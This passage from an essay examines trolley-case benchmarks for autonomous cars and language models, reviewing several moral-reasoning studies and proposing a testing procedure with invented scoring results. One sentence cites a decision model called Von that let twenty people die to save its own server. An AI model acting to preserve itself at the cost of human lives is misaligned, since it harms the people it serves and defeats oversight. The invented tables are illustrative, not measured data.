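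Trolley cases can be used to check whether a car's choices are stable, even if the stories are unrealistic and people disagree about the right answer. A tester could change the colour of a pedestrian's coat without making the pedestrian harder to see, or mirror the whole scene, including the side of the road that traffic uses. If the car then chose a different victim, engineers would have a fault to investigate. They would also need to see the scores of the two paths, in case the choice was nearly tied. Such tests are more useful because nobody can read a neural network's priorities. However, they would miss instability in everyday driving, and passing them would not certify the software as ethical. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* calls using dilemmas for that purpose a misapplication of thought experiments.

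### What could real crashes settle?

Some of this dispute is about facts that investigators could check, such as how often a car that was about to crash still had a choice between paths that endangered different people. Ordinary crash reports may not contain enough information to tell. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Atlanta in September 2026, in which another car hit a Waymo from behind at a red light. The report describes the cars' positions, the impact and a passenger's alleged injury, but not which options the software had evaluated.

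Investigators would need the software's records of whom it detected, which paths it compared and its risk estimate for each. They could then replay the crash in a simulator. If the car still had the time and grip to take another path, that would count against Himmelreich's worry about control. If driving slightly more slowly a few seconds earlier would have avoided the crash, that would support the engineers' focus on prevention. Investigators would also have to study near misses, because a car that swerves towards a cyclist to avoid a child, and hits neither, may never appear in a crash report.

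Even a large study could not show that trolley cases never happen. If investigators reconstructed 1,000 representative crashes and found no trolley cases, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of crashes studied. Such a result would greatly weaken the case for designing cars around these dilemmas, but it would not affect Keeling's argument about principles, which doesn't depend on how often the dilemmas occur.

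Injury rates across a fleet would be better evidence than trolley cases of how cars distribute risk. Researchers could compare injuries per million miles among passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, and between rich and poor neighbourhoods, before and after a software update. If an update made passengers safer and cyclists less safe, the company would have traded some people's safety for other people's, even if none of its cars had faced a trolley case.

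## What should a benchmark built from trolley cases measure?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset together with a rule for scoring performance on it. In an image benchmark, for example, people have labelled thousands of photographs, and a model's score is the share it labels correctly. A few hundred trolley cases could also serve as a dataset, since they can expose unstable choices. But nobody can label them in the same way as photographs, so a tester first has to decide what a high score would mean.

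### Scoring without an answer key

Travis LaCroix argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that trolley cases cannot show how ethical a machine is, because a moral dilemma has no right answer by design. Philosophers change the details of a dilemma until people's intuitions change, then look for a principle that would explain the change. This method can show that a principle explains people's intuitions, but not that turning the trolley is correct. Scoring a car against the majority's choices in the Moral Machine experiment measures how closely the car agrees with a group of people. LaCroix calls it a category mistake to present that agreement as a measure of ethics, and worries that companies will advertise cars as ethical because they did well on a standard set of dilemmas.

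Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts might reply that social acceptability is the best anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts this, but objects that researchers often present their results as if they had measured something more. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that if there are no objective moral facts, benchmarking ethics is impossible because there is no ground truth to compare a model with.

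LaCroix's conclusion about scores is right, but "no right answer by design" is a stronger claim than it needs. Thomson thought her cases had right answers, and changed her mind about one of them. The conclusion requires only that well-informed people still disagree about the answers. Some crash cases are not dilemmas, though, and for these a benchmark can mark an answer as correct. For example, if a car is heading for a pedestrian and the next lane is empty, almost everyone would agree that it should change lanes.

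A tester can still score consistency on the disputed cases, but a system can be consistently wrong. For example, Von, the decision model that let twenty people die to save its own server, would score very well on consistency.

### Right answers and right reasons

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing the morality of language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, their main distinction is between moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations.

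If a model answers that nobody should push the man off the footbridge, it may be responding to the fact that pushing would kill him, or it may be repeating the answer given in most discussions of the case. If the tester replaces the man with a shop dummy heavy enough to stop the trolley, a competent model should change its answer. Haas and colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across many situations.

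They describe several obstacles to testing for it. Models have been trained on most of the published test questions and the commentary on them, so testers need new ones, such as the example they give about artificial insemination. Models are also brittle. In one study, they gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

Another obstacle is that which details matter morally depends on the context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A test therefore has to vary both the details that matter and those that don't. The last obstacle is that moral norms differ between cultures, which better questions cannot fix. Haas and colleagues suggest that an international effort to develop tests for particular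 cultures may be necessary.

### Finding what matters in a messy story

Trolley stories are unusually tidy, because nearly every detail in them is there for a reason. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, suspected that this makes moral tests too easy. They gave six language models short stories and asked each model to do five things:

- list up to five morally relevant features
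- say how important each one is
- explain why it matters
- recommend what to do
- say what further information would help

People recruited online answered the same questions. Other participants, nearly 600 in each of two experiments, then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task.

The first experiment used 12 stories from earlier research. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. The second experiment used 12 new stories, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details added. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. There has been recent rain, a train passes and dogs bark. Three thin children in threadbare clothes also try to hug him. The task is to say what else Ethan should do.

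The table shows how often assessors would prefer a model's list of relevant features to the human one, calculated from the published estimates. A dash means the difference from people was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
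| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

The differences are modest, although Kilov and colleagues call the result a striking reversal. Three of the six models did about as well as people. The human answers were also better than typical, because the researchers picked the best of several for each story, whereas they used each model's first answer.

The two experiments also differ in more than one way. The second set of stories was new and contained irrelevant details, so the models may have struggled because of the details or because they hadn't seen the stories before. The human answers and the assessors were different too. Giving models the same new story with and without the rain, the train and the dogs would show whether the irrelevant details made the task harder.

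Professional philosophers did no better than other people in the second experiment. They may be no better at this task, or assessors without philosophical training may not notice what the philosophers do better.

### Grading the reasoning

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that test the moral abilities of language models. Three quarters of the papers compared models' answers with some reference answer, 41% checked consistency, and only 15% asked whether a verdict was reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues would rather judge a model as we judge one another in a society where people disagree. On their view, a reasonable agent

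- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range
- can justify them with adequate reasons
- treats morally similar situations alike
- makes only reasonable mistakes

They propose this standard but don't test any models on it. Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable, but that is easier than agreeing on one right answer. People who disagree about whether the bystander should pull the switch can still agree that nobody should turn a trolley away from one person and towards five.

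*MoReBench* (2025) tries to grade the reasons. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, in which an AI either advises a person or acts by itself. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones.

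Suppose that a crash scenario had only three criteria: recognising that swerving endangers someone who was safe (+3), considering whether to sound the horn (+2) and recommending something illegal (−3). An answer that recognised the danger, forgot the horn and recommended nothing illegal would score

(3 + 3) / (3 + 2 + 3) = 75%

A grading scheme like this could have a hidden bias toward one verdict. To check, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is reassuring, though a sample of 30 could miss a small bias.

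The 14 models in the main test satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. The 81% is less impressive than it looks because even an empty answer contains no harmful advice.

Lazar, who worked on both *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, has since defended the models. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that many of the experts' criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe something that most good answers would include, but 44% of the criteria they checked did not. After they had one language model rewrite those criteria in more general terms and another review the changes, the average score of the 13 models they compared rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

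This shows that the original scores depended heavily on how the experts phrased the criteria. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because looser criteria make any answer score higher. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the test hardly distinguished them. MoReBench's experts also wrote some deliberately poor answers, and scoring those with the new criteria would show whether the test still separates good reasoning from bad.

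Zhu and Lazar also gave models the experts' task of writing the criteria. Criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts had included. Zhu and Lazar recommend giving people and models the same task in future, because without a human score nobody knows whether 60% is good or bad. If the scores in the check on opposite conclusions are on the same scale as the models', the experts' best answers earned about 54%, though the experts wrote only about 500 words each.

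A benchmark should test a model's choices even when the model's reasoning gets a good grade. PaLM 2's explanation was that it was saving more people when its choice would kill more. According to Snoswell and colleagues, none of the 69 papers checked whether a model's stated justification was the real basis for its verdict.

### Leaving room for indecision

Most of the tests so far forced a choice between two outcomes. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a model may decline to choose. Its scenarios came from earlier studies of people and described two patients who needed the same kidney but differed in age, drinking habits, number of dependants or some combination of these.

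With only two options, people's answers went against the majority 17.3% of the time. Each model answered every question 60 times, and its answers differed from its most common one only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. The human figure measures disagreement between people, each of whom may have been certain, while the model figures measure variation in one model's repeated answers. Dickerson and colleagues see the low model figures as a failure to reflect human disagreement, and argue that the comparison is fair because many users may consult the same system. Even so, a model that contradicted itself 17% of the time would represent a divided public poorly. It would be better for its answers to state that people disagree.

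When "flip a coin" was available as a third option, people chose it in most scenarios, and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference to most models. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin flip because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. If so, a model shouldn't necessarily copy them. But a test still needs the coin-flip option, because a forced choice between claims that a system rates as equal can look like a preference or an inconsistency.

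A benchmark should measure whether a system is undecided in the same cases as people, not only how often it is undecided. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were to flip a coin. The models learned to choose the coin flip, but in more than 60% of the cases where they chose it, the person had made a definite choice. They also failed to choose it in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had.

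### Building the test

These findings suggest a procedure that would work for a language model and, with some changes, for a car's software in a simulator.

1. **Write new cases.** Change the story, not just the names, and keep some cases private, as MoReBench does with half of its scenarios. Testing the famous versions separately would show how much a system benefits from having seen them.
2. **Arrange them in minimal pairs and sort the pairs before running anything.** A sensitivity pair changes something that matters on almost any moral view, such as whether the next lane is empty. An invariance pair might only add a passing train to the story. Pairs that philosophers dispute, such as the ordinary switch and the loop, belong in a third set, which the tester reports but doesn't score.
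3. **Counterbalance positions and labels.** For a car, mirror the road.
4. **Offer more than two answers.** "Choose at random", "ignore personal features" and "I need more information" should be separate options, because treating people equally can mean either of the first two.
5. **Repeat every case, on more than one day.** With 20 runs of each version, chance alone can shift the answers of an evenly divided system by about 30 percentage points. With 100 runs, the figure is about 14.
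6. **Score each pair before averaging.** Otherwise a shift towards swerving in one pair can cancel a shift away from it in another.
7. **Give people the same test, twice.** Their answers are not an answer key, but they show how hard the cases are. If most people change their answer on an invariance pair, the tester should check whether the pair contains a relevant difference after all.

In the sixth step, the tester should also report how often repeated runs agree, because a system that tosses a coin every time will have the same average in both versions of a pair.

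### Scoring two systems

A test could have 100 sensitivity pairs and 100 invariance pairs. In each sensitivity pair, a car that cannot stop in time is heading for one pedestrian. In one version the next lane is empty, and the car should swerve. In the other, five people are standing in the next lane, and the car should stay in its own. Each invariance pair describes the same crash twice, with an irrelevant detail changed.

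In these invented results, System L always stays in its lane. System W compares the harm on each side, but irrelevant details sometimes change its choice.

| Result | System L | System W |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance pairs in which the answer changed | 0 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Sensitivity pairs with both answers right | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Sensitivity cases right, counted singly | 100 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
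| Pairs of either kind with the same answer twice | 200 of 200 | 95 of 200 |

If the tester treated every changed answer as an inconsistency, L would score 100% and W 47.5%. L never flips because its answer doesn't depend on anything in the case, even an empty lane that would let it spare the pedestrian. Scoring the sensitivity cases individually rather than in pairs also overstates L's performance, because L gets half of them right by always giving the same answer. Averaging its perfect flip rate with its zero on the sensitivity pairs would still give it 50%, so the tester should keep the two results separate.

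Staying in lane can be a respectable choice, and the duty of care that Gerdes proposes sometimes requires it. But a system that followed Gerdes's rule would swerve only if the other lane was empty, and would get all 100 sensitivity pairs right. L therefore loses points because it ignores what is on the road, not because it refuses to trade one life against another.

W's flip rate of 15% is an estimate from 100 pairs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%. If people taking the same test changed their answers in 10% of the pairs, the tester couldn't yet conclude that W was less consistent than the people were.

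A system that always answered "I need more information" would get the same marks as L. It would never flip, and it would fail every sensitivity pair, because those stories already contain all the information needed to answer. The same answer might be sensible in a disputed case, which is another reason to report disputed cases separately.

W could also have a serious prejudice that this test would miss. For example, it might always spare the executive when the car must hit either an executive or a homeless person, a choice that none of the 200 pairs involves. The tester could add 20 invariance pairs in which the two people swap places. W would change course in all 20, which would raise its overall flip rate from 15% to 29%, and reporting those pairs separately would show the cause. But testers can add such pairs only for prejudices they have thought of.
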